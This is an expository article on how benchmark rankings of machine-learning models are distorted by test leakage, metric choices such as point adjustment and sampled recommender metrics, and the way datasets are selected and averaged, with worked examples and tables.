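Test data can leak through examples that closely resemble the training data, as well as through exact copies. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks of tabular models and found leaks in 11. One of them, Gesture Phase, contains movements recorded in seven videos of three people. Researchers usually split it at random, so a model is tested on moments from the same videos it trained on. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do with a new person.

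Another of the 11 datasets contains Facebook posts, and the task is to predict how many comments each will receive. The same post appears at several points in time, and a random split scatters these records across training and test data. This especially benefits TabR, a neural network that looks up similar training rows before making a prediction. Rubachev and colleagues note that TabR made extreme gains by exploiting the leak.

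Bajemon and Rochet (2026), in *Scoring Without the Engine*, found a similar mistake in their own work. They were predicting which web pages AI search engines would cite, and had put the same questions to several engines. Their first split placed a question's results from one engine in the training set and its results from another in the test set. The full model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the actual citations, which fell to 0.36 when they kept all of a question's results on the same side of the split.

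The leak inflated the score of every model fitted to the data. A fixed scoring formula isn't fitted to the training questions, so the leak can't raise its score. With the corrected split, a flexible model that saw only the page content had a correlation of 0.10, slightly worse than the fixed formula's 0.12.

With language models, the leak often happens during pretraining, and how much a model gains depends on which test questions were in its training text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that MiMo-V2.5-Base lost points mainly in programming. Its highest score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 98.8 to 25.8 when leaked items earned no credit. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base lost heavily in programming, mathematics, science and general knowledge, which explains most of its fall from first to last.

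### The Temporal Graph Benchmark

Some leaks are in the program that runs the test. One example is the program for the Temporal Graph Benchmark, which includes the music, forum and cryptocurrency datasets whose rankings changed when past answers were withheld until they could have been known. Wang and colleagues audited these three datasets and a fourth, on yearly trade between countries, and found that some models received information too early in each.

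They attach two times to every correct answer, or label. The query time is when the model has to make its prediction. The availability time is the earliest moment at which all the activity summarized by the label has taken place. A fair test has to meet two conditions at each query time:

- Every event that the model has received happened before the query time.
- Every past label that it has received had become available by then.

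According to the benchmark's documentation, each daily label covers the following week. To check this, Wang and colleagues compared the labels with the recorded activity on each day from eight days before the query to eight days after. On the forum and cryptocurrency datasets, the labels matched the activity on one day much more closely than on any other. Each label covered only the sixth day of the documented week, the day that begins five days after the query time. The program that generated the labels confirmed this.

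The evaluation loop, the program that runs the test, goes through the events in order. At each query time it collects the model's predictions, scores them, and immediately gives the model the correct labels as input for later predictions. Suppose a query at the start of day 10 has a label that covers day 15. Nobody could know that label until day 16 begins, but the loop gives it to the model in time for the next query, on day 11, which is five days early.

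On day 11 the model must predict day 16, but it already has the true labels for days 11 to 15, so it only has to forecast the next day instead of skipping over five unknown days. On the music dataset the labels are available five to six days early, because the covered day doesn't line up exactly with the calendar days of the events.

Wang and colleagues made two corrections. They withheld every event from the query time onward, and they held each label in a queue until its availability time. They applied both corrections in training, validation and testing. Correcting only the test would have penalized models for learning to rely on labels that were missing at test time.

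#### What the corrections did to the scores

The main learned model in the audit is NAVIS, which keeps a running summary of the past. Its label-based mode uses past labels, and its event-based mode uses the record of activity. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a model identifies and ranks the ten largest shares of a user's activity.

| Dataset | Label-based mode | Event-based mode | Gap before | Differential drop | Gap after |
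|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.527 → 0.501 | 0.520 → 0.520 | 0.007 | 0.026 | −0.019 |
| Forum | 0.569 → 0.549 | 0.552 → 0.552 | 0.017 | 0.020 | −0.003 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.513 → 0.439 | 0.444 → 0.444 | 0.069 | 0.074 | −0.005 |

The order reverses on all three datasets. On the cryptocurrency dataset, the label-based mode starts 0.069 ahead but loses 0.074, while the event-based mode loses nothing and so finishes 0.005 ahead. This lead is small, but it held for all three seeds, and the scores varied by less than 0.001 between seeds.

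The label-based methods that relied more on the newest label lost more of their score. Repeating the last label scored 13 to 17 percent lower on the three datasets, while a slow-moving average of past labels scored 3 to 9 percent lower.

The trade dataset had the opposite leak. All of a year's trade carries the same date as the query for that year, so the loop passed the entire year's trade to the model before the model made its prediction for that year. A program that added up the trade scored a perfect 1.000. With the strict cutoff it scored 0.855, the same as repeating the previous year's answer. The event-based mode of NAVIS fell from 0.998 to 0.863, which tied it with the label-based mode.

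TGN, a graph neural network that keeps a memory for each user or country, received the same early trade data but gained only about 0.006 from the leak, according to a measurement that Wang and colleagues cite. TGN doesn't add up recent events directly, so it couldn't easily reconstruct the answer.

#### Ranks and limits

Wang and colleagues ranked eight methods before and after the corrections. The label-based mode of NAVIS fell from fourth to sixth on the music and forum datasets, and from a tie for first to seventh on cryptocurrency. The rank correlation (tau) between the two rankings was lowest on cryptocurrency, at 0.46. A mixture of simple averages of past labels and events came first on all three datasets before and after the corrections.

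The ranks exaggerate the changes on the cryptocurrency dataset. After the corrections, seven of the eight methods there scored between 0.439 and 0.454, so although NAVIS fell from first to seventh, it was only 0.015 behind the new leader. On the trade dataset, by contrast, tau was 0.90 even though the top scores had dropped by about 0.14, because the former leaders mostly fell into a tie.

Wang and colleagues retested only one learned model, NAVIS. Earlier papers had reported that simple methods based on past labels beat graph neural networks, which take events as input. The audit gives good reason to doubt that comparison, but it doesn't show how those networks would rank under the corrected rules.

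The NAVIS runs also used the hyperparameters that its developers had chosen under the old rules. Retuning might raise either mode's score a little, which could matter for leads of 0.003 and 0.005 but probably less for the lead of about 0.02 on the music dataset. Some of the original scores for the forum and cryptocurrency datasets come from the NAVIS paper rather than new runs.

The corrections are lenient about past labels. They make each label available at about the earliest moment someone could have computed it, and real systems would usually receive it later.

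### Random and time-based splits

Information from the future can also leak through an ordinary random split. If the data were collected over several years, a test row from March has training rows from both February and April. In real use, a model can't be trained on data collected after the moment of prediction.

Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets. In 53 of them, the only flaw was that the data might drift over time, and only 15 of those 53 had the dates needed for a time-based split. They therefore assembled eight datasets from industry, with tasks such as predicting house prices, loan defaults and delivery times. They compared XGBoost, TabR, a plain neural network, and a version of the plain network that first expands each number into a list of learned values. They tested these models on three time-based splits and three random splits of the same size, with 15 seeds each.

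XGBoost's lead over the neural networks shrank on six datasets when the test rows came from a later period than the training rows. On random splits, TabR beat the plain network at predicting restaurant cooking times and insurance purchases, but it trailed narrowly on both in the main time-based results.

These changes didn't overturn the general order. In the main time-based comparison, XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9, the network with expanded numbers 3.8, the plain network 5.0 and TabR 6.0. Only an ensemble of the expanded networks, at 2.4, ranked above XGBoost.

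Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may benefit from the leak in random splits or perform less well when data changes over time. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a time-based split both removes the leak and makes the test data less like the training data. Either way, the time-based result is the relevant one for someone who will use the model on future data.

#### Which earlier data to use for validation

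TabReD also split the data from before the test period by time, training on the oldest part and validating on the most recent. Cai and Ye (2025) argue in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* that this split handicaps the models. They kept the test data later in time and changed only how the earlier data was split.

Randomly dividing the data from before the test period into training and validation sets improved performance by an average of 2.2 percent across 11 models. This leaks nothing from the test period, since all of those rows come before it. In experiments with three neural networks, Cai and Ye traced the gain to two causes. Training on data right up to the test period, with the same validation set, improved performance by 1.6 percent. Making the time gap between the training and validation data closer to the gap between the training and test data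 added 0.6 percent.

They then proposed training on the most recent data and validating on an older block. The validation block can be older because it only has to show how well a model copes with data from a different time. This division gave the same average improvement as the random one, with much steadier results. Compared with TabReD's division, it increased the spread of scores by 17 percent on average, while the random division increased it by 154 percent.

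The choice between these two methods changed which model ranked first. With the random division, TabM had the best average rank, 2.75, ahead of CatBoost and XGBoost at 3.1. With the proposed division, CatBoost led at 2.1 and TabM fell to third at 4.0. Both methods preserve time order in the test and improve average performance equally, so neither ranking is clearly more correct. The proposed division gives steadier results, which is a reason to prefer it.

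Cai and Ye emphasize that models like TabR, which look up similar training rows and should benefit especially from recent ones, recover under the better divisions. But the old division wasn't a special handicap for TabR. In the averages for individual models, TabR gained 2.0 percent from the random division, while the plain neural network gained 4.3 percent.

### How often the order reverses

In *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, Upendra, Meyer and colleagues (2026) counted ranking reversals in a controlled experiment on models that make predictions from databases of linked tables. These models use labeled example rows to predict new rows without further training. The researchers gave the example rows extra columns derived from the correct answers, but left those columns out of the new rows.

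This leak often lowers scores because the model relies on a column that is missing when it makes predictions. One experiment compared a baseline with four variants, each of which changed one part of the system. It covered 13 tasks, with the leaked columns placed in the main table, in linked tables, or in all tables.

| What the variant changed | Reversals | Comparisons without ties |
|---|---|---|
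| Number of message-passing layers | 6 | 23 |
| Data used in pretraining | 12 | 23 |
| Component that makes the final prediction | 3 | 23 |
| Architecture of the network that encodes the tables | 11 | 23 |

In total, 32 of 92 comparisons (35 percent) reversed. One large reversal was on a task about clinical trial outcomes, scored from 0 to 1. The variant with a different prediction component trailed the baseline by 0.115 with clean data but led it by 0.170 when the main table contained leaked columns.

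Close scores explain only some of the reversals. In 20 of the 32, the leading model was ahead by more than 0.01 both with and without the leak, and in 12 of those it was ahead by more than 0.02. The 35 percent figure excludes 116 comparisons in which the models tied with or without the leak. All the reversals came from five of the 13 tasks. Upendra and colleagues planted the leaks themselves and didn't repeat the experiment with different example rows. They warn against treating their results as an estimate of how often leakage matters in general.

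The other audits don't provide that estimate either. About 14 to 21 percent of model pairs switched order in the daily datasets of the Temporal Graph Benchmark, and over 40 percent did in the Wikipedia graphs. Researchers had a reason to suspect these datasets, so the rates are weak evidence about benchmarks in general. The rates also depend on how many of the compared models could use the leak.

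Removing a leak requires knowing where it is. Upendra and colleagues deleted the columns that an automatic detector found most suspicious. In one case, this removed all three leaked columns but also ten legitimate ones, and the score got worse. They also tested the baseline on four tasks from a real sales database, where other fields might reveal the answer. Including those fields lowered the average score from 0.362 to 0.293, and automatic removal raised it only to 0.294.

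## How predictions are scored

Changing the metric can reverse the ranking of two models even when their predictions stay the same. Metrics weight mistakes differently, and architectures tend to make different mistakes, so a new metric can penalize one model more than the other.

### Self-loops in a molecule dataset

PCQM-Contact, the fifth dataset in the Long-Range Graph Benchmark, represents molecules as graphs of atoms. For each atom, a network must find the atoms that are far away in the graph but in contact with it in three-dimensional space. The network scores every atom in the molecule, and its result depends on how high it ranks the true contacts.

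The metric is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR:

MRR = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the rank of the *i*-th true contact and *N* is the number of true contacts. A true contact ranked first scores 1, one ranked second scores 1/2, and one ranked fourth scores 1/4.

The raw version ranks each true contact against all candidates, including the other true contacts. If an atom has three contacts and the network puts them in the top three places, its raw MRR is only 0.61, although it made no mistake. The filtered version removes the other true contacts before computing each rank, so this network gets the full score of 1. Tönshoff and colleagues found that the benchmark's paper specified the filtered version, but its code computed the raw one.

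The candidates also include self-loops, which pair an atom with itself. A self-loop is never a correct answer, but networks tend to rank it high because the benchmark scores a pair by how closely the two atoms' vectors match, and a vector usually matches itself well. Tönshoff and colleagues therefore added a stricter filter that also removes self-loops.

In a hypothetical case, an atom *h* has two true contacts, *s* and *t*, and *x* is a wrong candidate. Network P ranks the candidates in the order *h*, *s*, *t*, *x*, and network Q ranks them in the order *s*, *x*, *t*, *h*.

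| Metric | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Raw MRR | 0.42 | **0.67** |
| Filtered MRR | 0.50 | **0.75** |
| Filtered MRR without self-loops | **1.00** | 0.75 |

P's only error was ranking the atom itself first. With that candidate removed, P scores perfectly, while Q still ranks a wrong atom above a true contact.

The graph transformer GPS had a slight lead in the published results, which disappeared when Tönshoff and colleagues retuned all the networks and scored them with raw mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Filtering out the other true contacts raised the scores by about 3 points, but GPS still didn't lead. Removing self-loops from the same predictions added about 10 points more and put GPS slightly ahead again, because self-loops had lowered its score more than the others'. The lead is small, and the researchers had chosen the hyperparameters by raw MRR, so tuning for the final metric might change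 it.

### Recommenders ranked against a sample

A recommender ranks a catalogue of items for each user. To test it, researchers hide one item the user chose and check where the recommender ranks it. Ranking a large catalogue for every user is slow, so researchers often rank the hidden item against only a random sample of other items. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, the short version of a 2020 paper by Krichene and Rendle, shows that this shortcut can reverse which of two recommenders scores higher.

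Suppose a catalogue has 10,001 items, and each user has one right item. Model A ranks the right item 1st for 20 percent of users and 5,000th for the rest. Model B always ranks it 101st. Hit@10 is the share of users whose right item appears in the top ten.

| Metric | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit@10, full catalogue | **20%** | 0% |
| Hit@10, 100 sampled wrong items | 20% | **nearly 100%** |
| MRR, full catalogue | **0.20** | 0.01 |
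| MRR, 100 sampled wrong items | 0.22 | **0.63** |

B places 100 of the 10,000 wrong items above the right one, so each sampled item has a 1 percent chance of being one of them. On average, one item in the sample ranks above the right item, which puts the right item in about second place. In general, if the true rank is *r* among *n* items and the sample has *m* wrong items, the sampled rank is

1 + Binomial(*m*, (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1))

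where the second term is the number of sampled items that rank higher. B misses the sampled top ten only if at least ten of the 100 do, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. For A's unlucky users, about half the sample ranks higher, so the right item lands near 51st place and still misses.

Tenth place among 101 items corresponds to roughly 900th to 1,000th place in the full catalogue. The sampled Hit@10 therefore measures something close to Hit@1,000 on the full catalogue, and B is better on that measure. Testing more users or drawing new samples of the same size doesn't correct the ranking. Drawing a larger sample helps, but A would overtake B only with about 1,250 sampled items, an eighth of the catalogue.

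In an example from Krichene and Rendle, one of three recommenders ranked one of its five right items 2nd out of 10,000, while the others never ranked one above 40th. Its average precision, which here is the same as MRR, was ten times as high as theirs on the full catalogue. With 99 sampled items, it came last on average over 1,000 repetitions. In a test of real recommenders on a dataset of film ratings, sampling also made the worst one look best on metrics that emphasize the top of the list. Sampling does not distort the share of wrong items that rank below the right one, because a random sample estimates a share without bias.

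Krichene and Rendle also propose corrections. The simplest scales the sampled rank back up to the size of the catalogue:

estimated rank = 1 + (*n* − 1)(sampled rank − 1)/*m*

In the example with A and B, when one sampled item ranks higher, the estimated rank is 101, which is correct for B. But for 37 percent of B's users, no sampled item ranks higher, so the estimated rank is 1, which counts as a hit. B would therefore still win, by 37 percent to 20 percent. With 161 sampled items instead of 100, the corrected metric would put A ahead. The correction greatly reduces the sample needed, but Krichene and Rendle still advise researchers to avoid sampling when they can.

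### Random alarms that beat trained detectors

An anomaly detector watches a series of measurements, such as readings from a spacecraft or a server, and flags the time steps that look abnormal. Researchers usually combine two quantities: precision, the share of flagged steps that are truly abnormal, and recall, the share of abnormal steps that the detector flags. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

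F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of abnormal steps flagged, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of abnormal steps missed.

Many anomalies last for hundreds of steps. Under a rule called point adjustment, if a detector flags any step of an anomaly, the scoring program treats every step of it as flagged. According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), the reasoning is that one alarm is enough for a human operator to look at the data and find the rest of the anomaly. The rule is sensible for recall, but papers also computed precision after the adjustment, so one lucky flag can add hundreds of correct steps, while a false alarm adds only one error.

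If a detector flags steps at random with probability *q*, its chance of hitting an anomaly that lasts *L* steps is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*L*

With 1 percent of steps flagged, this is 10 percent for an anomaly of 10 steps and 99 percent for one of 500.

A hypothetical series has 10,000 steps, including two anomalies of 500 steps each. The random detector flags 1 percent of all steps. A careful detector flags 400 steps of one anomaly, misses the other and raises no false alarms. The table gives both detectors' F1 scores, using expected counts for the random detector.

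| Scoring rule | Random | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Every step counts separately | 0.02 | **0.57** |
| Point adjustment | **0.95** | 0.67 |
| Point adjustment for recall only | 0.18 | **0.67** |
| Point adjustment only if the detector flags at least 20% of the anomaly | 0.02 | **0.67** |

Kim and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) that, under point adjustment, random scores beat all seven published models on four of five benchmark datasets. A high adjusted score was therefore no evidence that a model had learned anything, though the models may still have learned something. In 2024, Liu and Paparrizos found in *The Elephant in the Room* that many papers on neural detectors still used point adjustment.

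### The metrics that replaced point adjustment

Researchers have proposed several replacements:

- PA%K, which Kim and colleagues proposed, adjusts an anomaly only if the detector flags at least *K* percent of it, as in the last row of the table.
- Range-based precision and recall consider whether the detector found each anomaly, how much of it and which part.
- Affiliation measures the time between each flag and the nearest true anomaly, so near misses earn credit.
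- VUS-PR combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds. It also gives partial credit just before and after each anomaly, and averages the result over many widths of this margin.

Liu and Paparrizos chose VUS-PR as the main metric for TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 series. On this benchmark, simple architectures and statistical methods often beat more elaborate neural networks. But Liu and Paparrizos also removed badly labeled data and tuned every method, so the new metric may account for only part of that result.

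*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the replacement metrics with detectors that had no skill, such as random noise. A metric failed on a series if a skill-free detector scored at least 90 percent as high as the best of six real ones. With a single random attempt on each of 250 series, affiliation failed on 11 percent of them and VUS-PR on 2 percent. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, affiliation failed on 98 percent and VUS-PR on 8 percent. VUS-PR failed less often because anomalies are rare in these series, typically covering about a third of 1 percent of the steps, so nearly all random flags are false alarms and precision stays close to zero however many attempts are allowed. On NAB, another benchmark, VUS-PR failed on a quarter of the series with 41 attempts.

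The replacement metrics resist random scores, but they still rank real detectors differently. Lyu ranked six real detectors under each metric and found that Kendall's tau between pairs of metrics averaged 0.68, which means about one pair of detectors in six changed order. On 84 percent of the series, the replacement metrics didn't all rank the same detector first. That figure is rough, because there were only six detectors and a single metric with a different top detector may be enough for a series to count.

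Giving partial credit around an anomaly can also inflate scores. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, found that random scores get an average VUS-PR of 0.03 on TSB-AD with no margin and 0.16 with margins of up to 128 steps. They propose AutoVUS, a version that chooses the margin separately for each anomaly by comparing the detector's gain with a random detector's.

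The researchers compare two detectors on a series with three anomalies. LOF reacts only near the anomalies, while SAND fluctuates throughout and raises a false alarm. SAND scores higher when each step is scored separately (0.225 to 0.198), but LOF scores higher under AutoVUS (0.605 to 0.261). The researchers chose this series to illustrate their own metric, so it doesn't show how often AutoVUS changes a ranking.

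### Confidence thresholds

Many models give each possible answer a confidence score, and a threshold determines which answers count as predictions. Lu and colleagues audited systems that extract relations, such as who founded which company, and most of the ranking reversals they found came from a change in the threshold rule.

DocuNet works well with a fixed threshold of 0.5, where its F1 score is 0.59. ATLOP systems instead use a threshold that the network learns. With the fixed threshold, their F1 scores are between 0.004 and 0.018, which is 47 to 61 points lower than with their learned thresholds. The scores they assign to relations still rank likely relations above unlikely ones, but 0.5 has no special meaning on that scale.

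A common threshold favors the systems it happens to suit, just as a shared training recipe does. It is fairer to choose each system's threshold by the same procedure on validation data, or to let a system use its own rule if that rule is part of its design.

Published scores already come from a mix of these practices. Of the ten papers on this task that Lu and colleagues could classify, seven used adaptive or learned thresholds, one used a fixed threshold and two didn't specify which.

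The threshold reversals concern a narrower measure than overall accuracy: how much better a system does on relations stated within one sentence than on relations that span several. Papers in this field often report this difference and treat a smaller one as a sign of better reasoning. Lu and colleagues compared systems on this measure, so their result shows that thresholds can reverse claims about reasoning, but not how often they reverse rankings on the main leaderboard.

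### Correct answers marked wrong

Scores also depend on how complete the annotations are. If annotators missed some true relations, a system that finds them has those correct predictions counted as false positives, and the penalty is largest for systems that make many predictions.

Suppose some documents contain 150 true relations but the annotators labeled only 100. A cautious system makes 70 predictions, of which 65 are labeled, 3 are true but unlabeled and 2 are wrong. A broader system makes 110, of which 68 are labeled, 35 are true but unlabeled and 7 are wrong. The cautious system has the higher F1 with the incomplete labels (0.76 versus 0.65), but the broader system has the higher F1 with complete labels (0.79 versus 0.62).

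DocRED, a standard dataset for this task, has the same problem. A later revision, Re-DocRED, added 10,887 relations to the 498 documents that Lu and colleagues used. They retrained several published systems on the original labels and scored the same predictions against both sets of labels. One system, DREEAM, led another, ATLOP, by 0.6 F1 points with the original labels, effectively a tie, but trailed it by 2.2 points with the revised ones. The reversal appeared with all three training seeds.

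When both systems were retrained on the revised labels, which are more complete, DREEAM led ATLOP by about 0.5 points. ATLOP had scored higher on the same revised labels when both systems were trained on the incomplete data. Rescoring old predictions is the right test for someone who wants to use the existing models, but the retrained comparison is more relevant to someone who plans to train a new model on the revised dataset.

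A larger sample suggests that correcting labels mostly reorders systems with close scores. Lu and colleagues rescored the released predictions of 45 systems on TACRED, another relation dataset, after human annotators corrected its labels. Of the 990 pairs of systems, 88 (9 percent) changed order, and all 88 were ties under the audit's statistical test.

### What makes one metric stricter than another

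A change that raises scores can either tighten or loosen a protocol, so the metric that gives the lowest scores is not necessarily the strictest. Removing self-loops from PCQM-Contact raised every network's score but tightened the protocol, because chemists don't need a network to rule out contact between an atom and itself. Testing a recommender on a random sample of its catalogue, such as a hundred items, can also raise scores, but it loosens the protocol because users see the top of the whole catalogue.

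Lower scores can be a sign of a better test. Lu and colleagues rescored programs written by three language models, using larger sets of tests that catch more bugs. One model's success rate fell from 83.5 to 76.8 percent on one benchmark and from 79.4 to 65.6 percent on another, but the order of the three models didn't change. The new scores are closer to what a user cares about, because a program that fails a valid test is wrong.

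Scoring each time step separately gives lower scores than point adjustment, but it isn't always better for anomaly detection. Liu and Paparrizos point out that it heavily penalizes slightly late alarms, even though annotators often disagree about exactly when an anomaly begins. A delay of a few steps matters little to an engineer who needs one prompt warning per failure. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) therefore includes rules suited to live monitoring, which count each anomaly as one event however long it lasts and can require detection within a set number of steps. A doctor who wants to know how long an irregular heartbeat lasted needs a metric that also rewards finding its full extent.

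Researchers should therefore choose a metric that fits the stated task, and do so before they see which model scores best on each one. They can also check a metric by scoring a random model and a perfect one. If the random model beats trained ones, as it did under point adjustment, the metric isn't measuring performance on the task. But a metric can pass this check and still be unsuitable. A random recommender would get only about 10 percent on the sampled Hit@10 and a perfect one 100 percent, yet B still scores higher than A.

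## Which tasks are included and how scores are averaged

A metric gives an architecture a score on each dataset. To get an overall score, researchers must decide which datasets to include and how to combine their scores. Either decision can change which architecture ranks first, even when every individual score is correct.

In long-term forecasting, networks predict hundreds of future time steps. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) describes the standard benchmark, which has eight datasets and four forecast lengths (96, 192, 336 and 720 steps). Researchers report both squared and absolute error, so each network has 64 results. Papers usually average these over the four lengths, and a ranking condenses them further.

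### Two winners from the same scores

Suppose A has an error of 0.50 on each of five datasets, while B has an error of 0.49 on four of them and 0.80 on the fifth.

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error (lower is better) | **0.500** | 0.552 |
| Datasets won | 1 | **4** |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.8 | **1.2** |

B's error is 0.01 lower on each of the first four datasets and 0.30 higher on the fifth. B would need more than 30 datasets like the first four to have the lower mean error. Win counts and ranks don't depend on the size of the gap, so they give the fifth dataset no more weight than any other.

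Changing the set of tasks can put either A or B ahead on all three summaries. B leads on all three if the fifth dataset is removed, and A leads on all three if four more datasets like the fifth are added.

The mean also depends on the units. If the fifth dataset used a scale on which its errors were a tenth as large, A's error there would be 0.05 and B's would be 0.08. The means would be 0.410 for A and 0.408 for B, so B would win even though its forecasts hadn't changed.

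### Fourteen forecasting datasets

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) compared eight models on 14 datasets in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, training about 5,000 networks to tune them. They found that slight changes to the setup or the metric undermined the common belief that newly published models are better than earlier ones.

The detailed figures here come from the preprint *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), which trained more than 3,500 networks to compare five models: the linear method DLinear, TimeMixer, and the transformers PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer. For each dataset, the researchers tuned the input length, learning rate, number of layers and width, then trained the chosen settings with three seeds. All models had the same search ranges except TimeMixer, whose larger versions needed too much memory.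 Repeating the search for some of the models and datasets gave mostly similar final errors, so luck in tuning probably doesn't explain much of the overall result.

One of the datasets, MotorImagery, consists of brain recordings. The table shows how much it affects the mean squared error.

| Model | Mean error, all 14 datasets | Mean error without MotorImagery | Average rank, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
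| iTransformer | **0.570** | **0.483** | **2.93** |
| TimeXer | 0.712 | 0.486 | **2.93** |
| PatchTST | 0.738 | 0.505 | **2.93** |
| DLinear | 0.797 | 0.505 | 3.21 |
| TimeMixer | 2,408 | 2,593 | 3.00 |

iTransformer leads TimeXer by 0.142 on the full set, and 98 percent of that lead comes from MotorImagery, where iTransformer's error is 1.69 and TimeXer's is 3.65. Without this dataset, iTransformer stays first, but its lead shrinks to 0.003. A reader of the full average would think that iTransformer was a much better forecaster in general, when it was much better on one dataset.

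TimeMixer's enormous mean comes from a single entry. On a dataset of exchange rates, its error at 336 steps averaged 134,815 over the three seeds, although its best run had an error of 1.58. This entry obscures TimeMixer's competitive results on most of the other datasets. The average rank places TimeMixer almost level with the leaders, but it counts the exchange-rate failure only as last place on one dataset, so it doesn't show the size of an error that a user would want to know about.

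Very small errors, by contrast, have too little effect on the mean. On a dataset of benzene concentrations, TimeXer's error is 0.0915, about 11 times DLinear's 0.0082, but the difference adds only 0.006 to TimeXer's overall mean. Forecasting researchers standardize each variable before computing errors, which removes the original units but doesn't make all datasets equally hard to predict.

The three-way tie in average rank is also fragile. Using each model's best run instead of the average over seeds puts PatchTST alone in first place, with an average rank of 2.71. Ranking those best runs by absolute error puts TimeMixer first, at 2.64.

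### Removing one forecast length

The choice of forecast lengths can matter as much as the choice of datasets. On the exchange-rate dataset, removing one length at a time from the preprint's results produces three different winners.

| Lengths included | Winner and error | Runner-up and error |
|---|---|---|
| All four | TimeXer, 0.697 | iTransformer, 0.700 |
| Without 96 | TimeXer, 0.898 | iTransformer, 0.902 |
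| Without 192 | TimeXer, 0.868 | iTransformer, 0.873 |
| Without 336 | DLinear, 0.297 | TimeXer, 0.581 |
| Without 720 | iTransformer, 0.386 | TimeXer, 0.442 |

DLinear moves from fourth place to first when the 336-step forecasts are left out, because its error at that length was 2.21, compared with 0.57 at 720 steps. The larger error at the shorter length may reflect a poor choice of settings, as with DLinear's weather forecasts in the study by Abdelmalak and colleagues. Still, someone who saw only the other three lengths would conclude that a linear method easily beats the transformers on exchange rates.

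### Counting similar datasets

Four of the eight standard forecasting datasets, the ETT datasets, come from two electrical power transformers, with an hourly and a 15-minute version for each. If researchers count wins by dataset, these two machines account for half of the results.

Suppose a new model loses on all four ETT datasets and wins on the other four, for a win rate of 50 percent. If its developers average the ETT results into one entry, then with the same forecasts it wins four of five comparisons, or 80 percent.

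The preprint describes a published model whose win rate rose from 33.3 to 71.4 percent when results were averaged over forecast lengths as well as over the ETT datasets. Merging similar datasets may therefore account for only part of the rise.

Merging them is reasonable, because two machines shouldn't count as four. But both ways of counting are defensible, so researchers who see the results first can pick the more flattering one.

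### Choosing datasets that favor a model

Researchers often have time to test on only a few datasets, which makes the choice of datasets more important. Each of the five models ranks first on mean error for some set of four datasets from the preprint's 14.

| Datasets chosen | Winner and error | Runner-up and error |
|---|---|---|
| ETTm2, benzene, Australian rainfall, KDD Cup | DLinear, 0.499 | TimeMixer, 0.514 |
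| ETTh1, ETTm1, weather, pedestrian counts | PatchTST, 0.331 | iTransformer, 0.341 |
| ETTh1, ETTh2, MotorImagery, Beijing air | iTransformer, 0.769 | TimeXer, 1.258 |
| ETTh2, benzene, KDD Cup, pedestrian counts | TimeMixer, 0.427 | PatchTST, 0.442 |
| ETTh2, weather, exchange rates, TDBrain | TimeXer, 0.567 | iTransformer, 0.574 |

These sets were deliberately chosen to be favorable, and some of the leads are small enough that new seeds might reverse them. But a set chosen without that aim can also favor one model. Of the 1,001 ways to choose four datasets from 14, 286 include MotorImagery, and iTransformer wins in all of those.

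Leaving out a competing model can also change the result. According to the preprint, the 2024 benchmark BasicTS+ recommended linear models for data without clear patterns, based on a comparison that left out PatchTST. In the preprint's retest on exchange rates, forecasting 96 steps ahead, PatchTST beat DLinear.

That rebuttal also depends on a selection. PatchTST's error was 0.0953 and DLinear's was 0.0963, practically a tie. At 720 steps, PatchTST's error was 1.52 and DLinear's was 0.57. The retest is a reason to doubt the advice, but it doesn't show the opposite is true.

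Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, are more concerned that the whole field uses the same few datasets. They argue that developers competing for small reductions in average error may adapt their models to those datasets without making them better at forecasting in general. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much of the reported progress comes from such adaptation.

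Better datasets alone may not settle the disagreements. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, also find contradictory results across studies, but they attribute much of this to researchers overlooking basic design choices and how these interact. If they are right, a model's advantage on well-chosen tasks may still come from something other than the component its developers credit.

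### The pooled winner and the winner on one system

Large online services often consist of many small programs, called microservices. Root-cause analysis is the task of identifying which program caused a failure. Benchmarks for this task test each method on several applications and rank the methods by a pooled score.

In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) ran 16 methods on three such benchmarks. Most of the methods are statistical, not neural networks, but the averaging problem is the same. The main analysis covered 11 systems and 778 failures, and they also used a second release of data from three of the applications.

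On that second release, CIRCA had the highest pooled accuracy of any published method, 66.3 percent. But on one of the applications, a ticket-booking service called Train Ticket, CIRCA scored 54.4 percent and SimpleRCA scored 80.0 percent. An engineer who ran a similar service and followed the pooled ranking would have chosen the less accurate method.

To see when this happens, let Δₛ be one method's lead over another on system *s*. Their pooled lead is the average of these values over the *k* systems, written Δ̄. The spread of the lead is

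√(Σ(Δₛ − Δ̄)² / (*k* − 1))

The table compares three pooled leads of similar size, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Lead on each system | Pooled lead | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARO over CIRCA, first release | 6.4, 14.4, 23.2 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
| CIRCA over SimpleRCA, second release | 20.0, 53.4, −25.6 | 15.9 | 39.7 |
| RCD over BARO, PetShop benchmark | −15.4, 19.2, 37.5, 12.5 | 13.5 | 21.9 |

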